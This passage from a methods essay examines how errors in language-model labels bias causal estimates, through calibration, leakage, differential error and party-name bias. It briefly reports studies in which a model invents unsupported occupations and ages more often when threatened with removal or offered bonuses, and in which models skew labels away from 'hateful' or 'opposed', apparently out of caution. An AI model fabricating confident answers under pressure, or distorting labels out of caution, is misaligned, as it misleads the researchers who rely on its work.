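Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models whose untuned and tuned versions are both public. They used a standard multiple-choice knowledge test and recorded the token probabilities of the four options. They tested the tuned versions twice, once with a plain prompt and once in the chat format that ordinary users get.

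| Model | Base version | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and the calibration error by 13.1 points, and the chat format added another 2.7. Asking the models to state their confidence did not help. The tuned models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it came from the user, and presenting it as the user's reduced the error.

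*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why base models can be well calibrated. Pre-training penalises a model for misplaced probability. If a base model were 70% confident on questions that it gets right 60% of the time, it could lower its penalty by being less confident, and training should already have made that easy improvement. This argument doesn't cover training on human preferences. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly from models of many sizes and found that base models giving short answers were well calibrated, while tuning by reinforcement learning broke the calibration. Step-by-step reasoning also broke it, which fits the theory, because a model can't predict how likely it is to reach an answer before working it out.

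A researcher who needs conditional probabilities from a model could therefore prefer a base model, even though it is somewhat less accurate and harder to use. But most of these tests use knowledge questions and score the model's confidence in an answer, whereas an estimator like NATURAL needs the whole distribution over drugs and outcomes, given a post.

In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked three models for the probability of each category in three collections of social-science texts. They then ran regressions with either the probabilities or the single most likely category as the outcome. The probabilities gave more accurate coefficients in only five of nine comparisons. With Qwen3-32B they did worse on all three collections, and on news sentences the typical error was 16.8 points with probabilities and 12.3 with the most likely category. The probabilities did better in all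 nine comparisons only after Wang and Li corrected the regressions with a sample of human labels.

### When the text is silent

A model's probabilities can also be wrong because they come from its training rather than the text. If a post says "I've been on A since March" but not how the treatment went, the model can only rely on what it learned in training about what patients on A usually report.

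Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, isolated this effect with the names of 995 famous people. They wrote short texts about ordinary people, gave them either a celebrity's name or an invented one, and had three models label the person's occupation, age and country as stated or implied in the text, with "cannot determine" as an allowed answer. When the text contradicted what a model had memorized about the celebrity, no model ever gave the memorized answer. When the text gave no information, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation in 17.0% of cases, the age bracket in 14.9% and the country in 6.8%. It never did so for invented names. Almost all of these labels (98.6%) were true of the celebrity, so they would have passed a check against outside records.

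The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When Wang and Song told GPT-5.6 Luna that experts would check its labels and that inaccurate annotators would be dropped from the project, the figure for occupation rose to 25.7%. When they promised a bonus for every specific answer, it rose to 29.3%. NATURAL also pushes the model toward specific answers by banning "unknown" for missing covariates, so those values come from the model's expectations.

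To see what this does to an effect, suppose that the model gets each patient's drug and severity right, but that a share k of its probability for the outcome comes from its own expectation and the rest from the text:

$$\tilde P(Y=1\mid R,x,t) = (1-k)\,P(Y=1\mid R,x,t) + k\,\pi(x,t)$$

Here π(x, t) is the improvement rate that the model would give for a patient with severity x on drug t without seeing any post. Averaged over all the posts from patients with severity x on drug t, the first term becomes 1 − k times the true improvement rate, and the second stays at k times the expected one. Subtracting drug B from drug A and averaging over all patients gives

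$$\tilde\tau = (1-k)\,\tau + k\,\tau_M$$

where τ is the true effect and τ_M is the effect that the model expects. If k is 0.2, the true effect is 5 points and the model expects 15, the estimate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 points. The same k arises if a random fifth of the posts say nothing about the outcome and the model falls back entirely on its expectation for those. Collecting more posts makes the estimate more precise, but it will settle at 7.

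A researcher can learn τ_M by asking the model for the two improvement rates without showing it any posts. The share k is harder to find. If the estimate is 7 and τ_M is 15, the true effect is 7 if k is 0, 5 if k is 0.2 and about 1.7 if k is 0.4.

A model's expectations about something other than the treatment can also bias the estimate. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that language models' ratings of business models moved by 12 to 13 points when an added sentence named a famous investor or entrepreneur as the backer rather than someone unknown. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that models rated the same content as angrier, more toxic and less educated when it was written in African American English than in standard American English. If the people who write one way are also more likely to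 get the treatment, this kind of bias looks like a treatment effect.

In Wang and Song's experiment, replacing the name with a placeholder eliminated all the unsupported occupations, ages and countries, as did a warning that the person might merely share a celebrity's name. If the drug's name is hidden in a drug study, though, the model's expectation will be the same for A and B, so τ_M becomes zero. The estimate in the example would then be 4 instead of 7, which is closer to the truth but too small, as it would be for any true effect.

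### Why overall calibration is not enough

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can give the wrong effect. In a new example without confounding, equal numbers of patients took A and B, and 60% improved on A and 40% on B, so the true effect is 0.20. A model detects improvement from the patients' posts with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 for both drugs, and it doesn't take into account which drug the patient took.

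If the model gives labels, the share of posts that it labels "improved" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 for A and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 for B. The difference is 0.12 instead of the true 0.2, because equal error rates in the two groups always shrink the difference.

Suppose the model instead gives probabilities that are calibrated over all the posts. Half of all patients improved. Among the posts that look like an improvement, the share of real improvements, and so the calibrated probability, is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.2 for the other posts. The average probability is then 0.56 × 0.8 + 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.536 for A and 0.44 × 0.8 + 0.56 × 0.2 = 0.464 for B. The difference is 0.072, a worse estimate than the labels gave, even though a calibration test on all the posts would find no error.

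The effect shrinks twice. Misreading first multiplies it by 0.6 (the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate), as it does with labels. The probabilities then pull every post towards the overall average of 0.5, which multiplies it by 0.6 again. A model that answers 0.5 for every post is also perfectly calibrated overall, but it gives an effect of zero. This is a practical danger. Wang and colleagues fitted standard recalibration methods on 1,000 labelled examples per dataset and often brought errors above 0.4 down to below 0.03, but mostly by pushing all the probabilities towards the average.

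Calibration within each treatment arm solves the problem. For drug A, the share of posts reporting a real improvement is 0.48 / 0.56 = 0.857 among those that appear to report one and 0.12 / 0.44 = 0.273 among the rest. For drug B, the shares are 0.32 / 0.44 = 0.727 and 0.08 / 0.56 = 0.143. With these probabilities, the averages are exactly 0.60 for drug A and 0.40 for drug B, because the average of calibrated probabilities within a group always equals the group's true rate. When there are confounders, the probabilities have to be calibrated within each combination of treatment and covariates.

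| What the team averages | Drug A | Drug B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Labels | 0.560 | 0.440 | 0.120 |
| Probabilities calibrated over all posts | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.072 |
| Probabilities calibrated within each drug | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Probabilities from a model that expects 75% on A and 25% on B | 0.705 | 0.295 | 0.411 |

To be calibrated within each arm, the model has to adjust its probabilities for the same words by the right amount depending on the drug. In effect, its probabilities must already reflect the true improvement rates on A and B. The last row applies the same calculation to a model that uses the drug but assumes an effect of 50 points, and the resulting estimate is more than double the true effect. A model that ignores the drug understates the effect, and one that uses the drug gives the right estimate only if the effect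 it assumes is right. The problem is smaller when the posts are clear. With a sensitivity of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, probabilities calibrated over all posts would give an estimate of 0.184.

To test calibration within each arm, a researcher needs true values for posts from that arm. The error will often differ between arms, because people who get different treatments tend to write differently. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) illustrates how much writing can matter. On a knowledge test in African languages, seven models' stated confidence was off by 0.561 on average and their token probabilities by 0.429, while in English the two methods were about equally good.

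### When the model has already read the answer

A model's expected effect comes from its training data, which may include the trial the researcher uses as a benchmark. If the expected effect equals the trial's result, the formula above moves the estimate towards that result as k grows, and with k = 1 the two match exactly even though the posts contributed nothing. A comparison with a published trial therefore can't show whether the model inferred the effect from the posts or reproduced it from its training data. This problem is called training leakage, or look-ahead bias when the leaked information is about events later than the text.

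According to Ludwig and colleagues, leakage distorts a test of predictions if the researcher's sample favours texts that the model saw in training and the model does better on those texts. They compare this to omitted variable bias, with presence in the training data as the missing variable. To see how common the problem is, they gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress, and the model completed 344 of them word for word. It did the same for 60 of 10,000 financial headlines. When the prompt told it to ignore everything after the relevant date, the numbers were 330 and 73, so the instruction did not help. GPT-4o also predicted correctly whether a bill would pass the House in 91.2% of cases, but this proves little by itself, because only 7.4% of the bills passed and always answering "no" would have been right 92.6% of the time.

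Exact reproduction is a strict test. Sarkar and Vafa (2024, *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*) looked instead for predictions that nobody could have made at the time. They gave a model transcripts of company earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked for the risks the company would face in 2020. "COVID-19", a term that did not yet exist, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. They also asked for the winners of House elections with margins between 0.5% and 2%, which should be close to coin tosses, and the model was right 70–80% of the time. Removing names and dates from the texts did not reliably prevent such leakage, because the model could still identify the company in 70% of the calls.

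Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure recall separately for each case. They give Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name and a date, ask whether the share price went up or down, and allow "unknown" as an answer. The combined probability of "up" and "down" measures the model's apparent recall. For the day in July 2020 when Kodak's shares soared after news of a government loan, the probability of "up" was 0.9999. On average, the measure is well above zero for dates before the model's training data end in December 2023, and almost zero for later dates.

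They then found that forecasts from news headlines were more accurate where recall was stronger. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall made the model's signal about a third more predictive of the next day's return, but this link disappeared in the 2024 data. A drug study could run a similar check by giving the model only the names of the drugs and the outcome measured, then asking for the trial's result, although a model can be influenced by information it cannot state on request.

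The most direct protection is to use a model trained only on text from before the events. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents a family of models with fixed training cutoff dates. A portfolio built on scores of past news earned 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) when the scoring model had been trained on text from later years, and 28.3 when it had not. This inflation is moderate, in a field where outcomes are hard to predict anyway. Ludwig and colleagues add other safe cases, such as confidential documents that never reached the internet, and texts published after the release of a model whose weights are fixed and public.

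Medical trials are the case closest to the drug example. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested how well several models could forecast whether Phase 3 cancer trials would be completed, using 2,366 registry entries. The models recognised most of the trials and recalled many of the outcomes. Testing only on trials that posted their results late did not exclude recall, because the outcomes may have been known earlier. On trials whose outcome came after the training data ended, the best model ranked a completed trial above an uncompleted one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so some of its skill did not come from recall.

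Other tests found little sign of leakage. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reported recalling 14 of 180 papers, but none of the effect sizes it gave came within 0.20 of the published one. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o forecast the results of papers from 2024, after its training data ended, more accurately than those from any earlier year. Sarkar and Vafa warn against reading too much into such comparisons, since the later cases may be easier to predict.

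Leakage can also affect a randomised trial. Researchers sometimes ask a model to predict each participant's outcome from pre-treatment information, then adjust for the prediction to reduce noise. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) points out that if the model has seen the outcomes, the prediction is no longer a pre-treatment covariate, and adjusting for it may bias the estimate.

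### When there is no text at all

At k = 1 the researcher no longer needs any reports. Some companies and researchers now describe a person to a model, show it one of two versions of a web page or message, and record its response as if a human had given it. The difference in responses between the versions is then the model's predicted effect, which may differ from the effect on people.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) tested this in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, using a public archive of headline experiments from the website Upworthy. The model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect on human readers. The gap closed after the researchers used human data to learn how the model's answers relate to people's behaviour and converted the answers accordingly.

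The translation depends on two assumptions. Surrogacy means that, once we know a person's covariates and the model's answer, knowing the treatment doesn't help predict what the person would do. Comparability means that the model's answers relate to human behaviour in the same way in the new experiment as in the human data. Surrogacy fails in the example with rates of 0.6 and 0.4, because a post that looks like an improvement is a real one 86% of the time on drug A and 73% of the time on drug B. A translation that ignores this difference gives an effect of 0.072 instead of 0.20.

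The model's answers also vary randomly, so a single answer per simulated person is noisy, and this noise shrinks the translated effect towards zero. Persson and colleagues recommend averaging several answers for each person, which takes little extra compute. Researchers can check surrogacy on past experiments that have human outcomes, but for a new treatment they cannot verify the assumptions without new human data. Ludwig and colleagues similarly treat simulated subjects as a way to get more precision out of a small sample of real responses, not as a full replacement for them.

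## What happens when the model labels the outcome?

In many studies, reliable records show who was treated and only the outcome has to come from text. (Errors in labelling the treatment work differently.) Suppose a health service offers coaching to 10,000 smokers chosen by lot from 20,000 applicants. A year later, all 20,000 write a few lines about how they are getting on, and a language model labels each report "stopped" or "still smoking". A careful reader would find that 30% of the coached people and 20% of the others had stopped, so the true effect is 10 percentage points. The lottery rules out confounding, and chance moves the estimate by little more than a point in groups this large, so any bigger deviation comes from the labels.

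### From error rates to an estimated effect

Let p be the share of a group who really stopped, s the model's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The model labels a share s of the people who stopped as "stopped", along with a share f of the people who did not. The labelled share, q, is the sum of the two:

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (s-f)\,p$$

If nobody had stopped, the model would still report a share f. From there, each extra point in the true rate raises the labelled share by s − f points. With 1 for the coached group and 0 for the others, the estimated effect is

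$$q_1 - q_0 = (f_1 - f_0) + (s_1-f_1)\,p_1 - (s_0-f_0)\,p_0$$

If both groups have the same error rates, the first term is zero and the rest simplifies to (s − f)(p₁ − p₀). The estimate is then the true effect multiplied by s − f, which is less than 1 for any imperfect model. The estimate has the right sign unless f is larger than s, in which case the model does worse than guessing.

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 in both groups, the model labels 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 30.5% of the coached people and 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 22% of the others as "stopped". The estimated effect is 8.5 points.

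Suppose that coached people write more openly about cravings and setbacks, even when they have stopped, and that the model labels some of these reports as failures. Its sensitivity in that group falls to 0.75, and the estimate falls to 4 points. Suppose also that uncoached people often write that they are about to stop, and that the model counts some of these plans as successes. Its false-positive rate among them rises to 0.12, and the estimate becomes −1.6 points, so a programme that got an extra 10 people in every 100 to stop appears slightly harmful.

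| Errors | Coached, labelled "stopped" | Others, labelled "stopped" | Estimated effect | Accuracy, coached and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 20.0% | +10.0 points | 100% and 100% |
| Same rates in both groups | 30.5% | 22.0% | +8.5 points | 93.5% and 94.0% |
| Lower sensitivity among the coached | 26.0% | 22.0% | +4.0 points | 89.0% and 94.0% |
| Also more false positives among the others | 26.0% | 27.6% | −1.6 points | 89.0% and 88.4% |

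The model's accuracy is nearly the same in both groups, 89.0% and 88.4% (last row), but its mistakes differ. Among coached people, 750 of the 1,100 mistakes are missed successes, while among the others, 960 of the 1,160 are false successes. A team that checked only the accuracy in each group might conclude that the model handles both equally well. Collecting more reports doesn't correct the estimate. With 10,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.8 to −0.4, so the team would report a statistically significant harm.

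The two kinds of error also change the estimate by different amounts. False positives can arise only among people who still smoke, who make up 80% of the uncoached group, so each extra point in that group's false-positive rate lowers the estimate by 0.8 points. Each point of sensitivity lost in the coached group lowers it by only 0.3 points, because only 30% of that group stopped smoking. The imbalance grows as the outcome gets rarer, and a small difference in false-positive rates between the groups can then cause an error larger than the effect itself.

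Differential error can also inflate an effect. If the model's sensitivity were 0.75 among the uncoached people and its false-positive rate 0.12 among the coached ones, the estimate would be 16.4 points. Differential error can also produce an estimated effect when there is none. If coaching had no effect and 20% of both groups had stopped, the errors in the last row of the table would produce an estimate of −8.6 points. Equal error rates never do this, because they multiply the true effect by s − f, and zero times s − f is zero. They only make a real effect harder to detect. With the error rates in the second row, the study would need about 44% more people to have the same chance of detecting the effect as with perfect labels.

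*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared the two kinds of error in a simulation of 10,000 hospital records. The simulated study estimated whether a new antibiotic causes more adverse events, using logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. The true coefficient was 1.0. A labeller that got 15% of the records wrong at random gave an estimate of 0.62. A second labeller was right 93.6% of the time but missed 25% of the events among treated patients and 1% among the others, and it gave 0.37. A third was right 93.8% of the time but missed 3% of the events among treated patients and 30% among the others, and it gave 1.43. The least accurate labeller gave the estimate closest to the true value, while the other two, almost equally accurate, gave estimates that were wrong in opposite directions.

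### Adjustment, and outcomes that are scores

Adjusting for confounders does not fix the problem. Shu and Yi (2019), in *ipwErrorY*, consider inverse propensity weighting with a mislabelled yes-or-no outcome. If the error rates do not depend on covariates or treatment, the weighted estimate converges to (s − f) times the true effect, where s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate. In the first section's migraine forum example, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 therefore turned a true effect of 20 points into an estimate of 16.

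Equal error rates in the two treatment groups don't guarantee that the estimate has the right sign if those rates vary with covariates. Suppose coaching raises the success rate of heavy smokers by 20 points and lowers that of light smokers by 15, and there are equally many of each. The true average effect is +2.5 points. If s − f is 0.5 for heavy smokers' reports and 0.9 for light smokers', the estimate is (0.5 × 20 − 0.9 × 15)/2 = −1.75 points. The sign can flip only when the effects point in opposite directions. If coaching helped both kinds of smoker, the estimate would be too small but still positive.

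Numerical scores work somewhat better than yes-or-no labels, whose errors always depend on the true value because a true "yes" can only be mistaken for a "no". A score can be too high or too low, and if its errors average zero within each group, the estimated difference between the groups is right on average. Errors that average zero only over the whole sample can still bias that difference. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through a case in which the model scores one half of the sample slightly too high and the other half too low by the same amount. If it adds half a point to every score in one group and subtracts half a point in the other, the mean error is zero but the estimated difference is wrong by a full point.

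### Party names in political statements

In the smoking example, we assumed that the model's errors differ between groups. An experiment on Austrian politics tested whether a single word can cause such a difference. In the original version, which Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer published in 2018, ten people read 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and judged whether each was positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. The researchers had removed all party names and then inserted one of four at random, or none. "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might become "We Greens stand for...". Any systematic difference in how people judged versions of the same sentence therefore comes from the name.

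Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Each model labelled all five versions of the 200 statements ten times, and the researchers used the majority label. The table gives the effect of each name compared with no name, as coefficients from a regression for ordered categories. A positive coefficient means that readers judged a statement friendlier to immigration with the name than without it.

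| Party name inserted | Ten human readers | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +1.06 | +2.19 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 0.00 | +1.03 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −0.80 | −2.77 |

People reacted only to the two parties at the extremes, while the models reacted to all four, and more strongly. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), converts the coefficients for the Green name into probabilities. For a typical statement, the name raised the chance of a positive label by 22 percentage points among people and 45.6 points among the models. Part of the gap may come from the models' consistency, because disagreement among ten people adds noise that shrinks such coefficients.

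The errors also differed in direction. When the Social Democrats' name was added to statements that GPT-4o had labelled neutral, the model relabelled 18% of them as positive and none as negative. Human readers changed about as many labels in each direction. Errors in both directions partly cancel out when parties are compared, but errors in one direction add up.

If a researcher used these labels to compare the parties' positions, the party would be the treatment and the position the outcome. Across all statements, the Greens' name raised the models' share of positive labels by 13.9 percentage points, and the Freedom Party's name lowered it by 15.9. Even if the two parties had published the same sentences, the share labeled positive would have been 29.8 points higher for the Greens.

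A party's name can be legitimate evidence of what a statement means. In Vallejo Vera and Driggers's example, a promise to take care of the situation with the immigrants means something different from a Green politician than from a Freedom Party politician, and an expert would also use the name to interpret it. Using the name is harder to justify when the question is how far the parties really differ, because the labels then already contain the model's answer. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers told the model to ignore the party, the names still influenced the labels.

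The effect depends on the topic. In a repeat of the experiment with 200 statements on mostly less divisive subjects, from parliamentary debates and press releases, the labels did not differ systematically between parties. All four models are old, so the sizes in the table may not apply to current ones. The experiment is easy to repeat with any model, since it needs only two versions of each text and no human labels.

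Relabelling political news with a language model can reverse a published finding. Rozenas and Stukal reported in 2019 that Russian state television was about 24 percentage points more likely to mention the country's officials in good economic news than in bad. Yang and Wang relabelled the news items with eight models, and the labels from two of them, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, reversed the sign of the difference. The original labels came from paid online workers, so they may contain errors too. But the labellers disagreed with one another on 29% to 66% of the items, so some of their labels must be wrong.

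### Reluctance to give unpleasant labels

A label's meaning can also lead a model to err. A model trained to be polite and harmless may call too few posts hateful, or it may call too many hateful out of caution. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three small open models (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with 7 billion parameters) on six tweet-labelling tasks with four prompts, and compared their labels with the benchmark's human labels.

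In a set of 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% of the authors opposed it according to the human labels. With the plain prompt, the share was 27.9% for Zephyr and 43.9% for each of the other two models, because all three labeled many of these authors neutral. The best of the twelve combinations of model and prompt gave 53.9%. A prompt that stressed safety and fairness lowered Mistral's figure to 37.1%.

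On hate speech, the three models erred in different directions:

| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets labelled hateful | Share labelled hateful (human labels: 43.0%) | What a 10-point difference between two groups would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% | 4.45 points |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% | 3.45 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 4.02 points |

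The formula for the labelled share reproduces the fourth column. For Zephyr, it gives 0.239 + (0.684 − 0.239) × 0.43 = 0.430. This matches the human figure exactly, but only because the model's two kinds of error happen to cancel at this rate. In a collection where 20% of the tweets were hateful, the model would report 33%.

We calculated the last column from Kotte's error rates, assuming that they are the same in both groups. Zephyr gets the overall share right and Mistral is off by 32 points, but they are almost equally bad at measuring a difference between two groups. An error in the overall share cancels out in the comparison if it is the same in both groups. So a researcher can't judge whether a model is suitable for a causal study by checking whether it gets the overall share right.

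If the labeling error differs between the groups being compared, the bias can be large. A study that compared tweets from before and after a new platform rule, but switched from Zephyr to Mistral in between, would find that hate speech had risen from 43% to 75% even if the true rate had not changed.

Kotte attributes these patterns to the models' later training but does not claim to have proved it, since the three models also differ in their basic design and data. The models are also far smaller than those most researchers would choose, and Kotte warns against applying the error rates to larger ones. The abortion result comes from a single topic, but gaps of 24 to 40 points are much larger than chance would produce with 280 tweets.

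Greater accuracy does not necessarily remove such errors. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) used 1,265 news articles that experts had labelled as left, centre or right to estimate how a friendlier or more hostile tone towards a group of topics affects that label. Only the source of the ideology labels changed between estimates. GPT-4o-mini, after extra training on such labels, agreed with the experts far better than the other models did, with an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 72 against 50 and 55. Yet tone had a significant effect for three of nine topic groups with this model's labels, and for no group with the experts' labels.

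Chatterjee concludes that the extra training taught the model to use tone as a proxy for ideology. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The largest of these effects is 0.023 of the distance between neighbouring categories. Nine topic groups and four sources of labels give 36 tests. About two would be significant by chance, and four were. Also, finding a significant effect with one set of labels but not with another does not show that the two effects differ significantly.

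### Whose reading the model reproduces

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) provide more reassuring evidence on a common worry, that models read texts as the majority would and overlook how minorities see them. For *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, they used four datasets of toxic, offensive and polite messages that record the gender, education and, in three cases, race of each human annotator. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash each label the messages with three prompts, and calculated how often the models agreed with each group of annotators.

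The probability of agreement was between 0.46 and 0.55 for every group. The small differences also changed direction between datasets. For example, the models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, and more with non-white annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when researchers label data with these models. They tested only three models, and only on English texts.

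This finding is compatible with those on party names and hate speech, because it concerns the people who read the texts, whereas differential error depends on who wrote them. A model can agree equally well with male and female annotators and still misread more of the reports from one treatment group. The study on African American English in the previous section looked at writers and found differences.

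Brown and colleagues did find one strong predictor of the models' agreement with human annotators, which was how much the annotators agreed with one another. The models did worst on messages that divided the annotators. This matters for causal studies because a treatment can make texts clearer or vaguer. If coached smokers write more nuanced reports than uncoached smokers, the model will make more mistakes on the coached smokers' reports, even if it has no bias against coaching.

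### When the treatment changes how people write

The lottery makes the two groups alike only before the coaching starts. People write their reports afterwards, when the coaching may have changed their writing style as well as their smoking.

Suppose the coaching has no effect on smoking, and 30% of each group has stopped. It does teach people to write more explicitly, so 70% of the coached people write things like "I have not smoked since March", compared with 30% of the others. The rest write things like "three months on and going strong". The model recognises 95% of the successes in explicit reports and 65% in the rest, with a false-positive rate of 0.05 for both. Its sensitivity is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.86 among coached people and 0.74 among the others. It labels 29.3% of the coached people and 25.7% of the others as having stopped, so a programme with no effect appears to raise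 the quit rate by 3.6 percentage points.

The model in this example is not told who received coaching, and it labels identical reports identically, so hiding the treatment from it would change nothing. The 3.6 points are a causal effect of coaching on the share of reports the model labels as successes, not on smoking.

The same problem occurs in medical trials that involve no text. Heng and Shaw (2022), in *A Model-Free and Finite-Population-Exact Framework for Randomized Experiments*, discuss a large trial of finasteride, a drug for preventing prostate cancer. Doctors diagnosed the disease in 18.4% of the men on the drug and 24.4% of those on placebo, but they found the aggressive form in 6.4% and 5.1% respectively. Several later studies suggested that misdiagnosis might explain why the drug appeared to prevent the cancer but promote its aggressive form, since a drug that changes the size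 of an organ or the pattern of a tumour can make the disease easier or harder to detect.

Heng and Shaw describe another way bias can enter when people know which treatment they received. Treated patients may overstate their improvement because they expect it, or play down their disappointment out of politeness. In a study based on such reports, a careful reader would record the same wrong outcome as the model, so comparing their labels would not reveal the error.

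Writing style can affect a model's judgement more in some tasks than in others. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had a Llama model and Qwen 2.5 72B grade students' answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing, including versions written informally or with the phrasing of non-native speakers. In mathematics, both models gave almost everyone near-perfect marks, whatever the style. In essays, they consistently marked the informal and non-native versions below the human grades. A trial of a language course that used such essay marks to measure the quality of students' arguments would probably find an improvement even if the course had taught only grammar.

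Yang and Wang reanalysed a randomised trial of a reading programme, which Kim and colleagues had reported in 2021. The trial included 5,494 pupils in the first two years of 30 American primary schools. Trained people had scored the pupils' argumentative writing, and the programme raised scores on social-studies topics by 0.44 standard deviations. Yang and Wang had eight models score the same texts by the same rubric and repeated the analysis. With every model, the estimated improvement was significant but smaller, ranging from 0.19 standard deviations with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B.

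If a model's errors are unrelated to the programme, the effect in standard deviations should shrink roughly in proportion to the correlation between the model's scores and the human ones. This predicts an effect of about 0.32 for gpt-oss-120B, which had the highest correlation at 0.73, and about 0.29 for Gemma-3-27B, at 0.65. But Gemma's scores gave a larger effect than gpt-oss's. Agreement with people was therefore a poor guide to which model came closest to the human estimate, and at least some of the models probably made different errors for the two groups of pupils. Gemma did well in this study, but it was also one of the two models that reversed the finding on Russian television.

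The programme taught vocabulary and background knowledge, which can change a text's style as well as the quality of its argument. The human scores are also an imperfect standard, because people may be impressed by vocabulary too.

Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, propose a procedure for trials of this kind that does not require the model to be right. They first train a program on part of the texts to predict which group each text came from, then test it on the rest. If it predicts better than chance, the treatment has changed the writing. This test is valid however the program works, but it cannot distinguish a change in the outcome from a change in style.

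A language model then looks at the first part of the texts to find out what has changed, and suggests themes on which the groups differ, with a scale for each. An expert scores the remaining texts on these scales without knowing which group each text came from, and the researchers estimate the effects from the expert's scores. Modarressi and colleagues insist on expert scoring because they think nobody can guarantee that a model's scores measure what the theme describes. They have demonstrated the procedure on two groups of academic abstracts, with Google's Gemini as the model and a member of their own team as the expert, but not yet on a randomised trial.

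## What happens when the model labels the treatment?

In the smoking example, a list showed who had received coaching, and the model worked out who had stopped smoking. Often the model has to work out who received the treatment instead. Suppose a breath test reliably shows which of 10,000 smokers have stopped, but only their doctors' notes mention coaching, so a language model reads the notes. The clinic coached 1,000 of the smokers, chosen at random. Of these, 30% stopped, compared with 20% of the others, so the true effect is again 10 percentage points.

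The model recognises 700 of the 1,000 coached people and misses 300. It also labels 3% of the other 9,000 as coached, which makes 270 false positives. Its accuracy is 94%. If its errors have nothing to do with who stopped smoking, the researcher sees this:

| Model's label | People | Really coached | Stopped | Share who stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached | 970 | 700 | 264 | 27.2% |
| Not coached | 9,030 | 300 | 1,836 | 20.3% |

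The estimated effect is 6.9 points instead of 10.

### How the estimate shrinks

Each row of the table mixes coached and uncoached people, and two mixtures differ less than two pure groups. Call a person flagged if the model labels them as treated. Let v be the model's precision, and let u be the share of unflagged people who were really treated. With μ₁ and μ₀ for the average outcomes of the truly treated and untreated, the estimate is

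$$\hat\tau = [v\mu_1 + (1-v)\mu_0] - [u\mu_1 + (1-u)\mu_0] = (v-u)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

The estimate equals the true effect multiplied by v − u. In the example, v is 700/970 = 0.72 and u is 300/9,030 = 0.03, so the estimate is 0.69 times the true effect. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) traces this result to a 1973 article by the economist Dennis Aigner.

If the model had labelled the outcome with the same error rates, the factor would have been its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.67, however common the outcome was. For a labelled treatment, the factor depends on how many people were treated. Here is the same model, with the same error rates, in three populations:

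| Really treated | Accuracy | Precision | Treated share of unflagged people | Estimate as a share of the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.5% | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 94.3% | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 96.7% | 0.19 | 0.003 | 0.19 |

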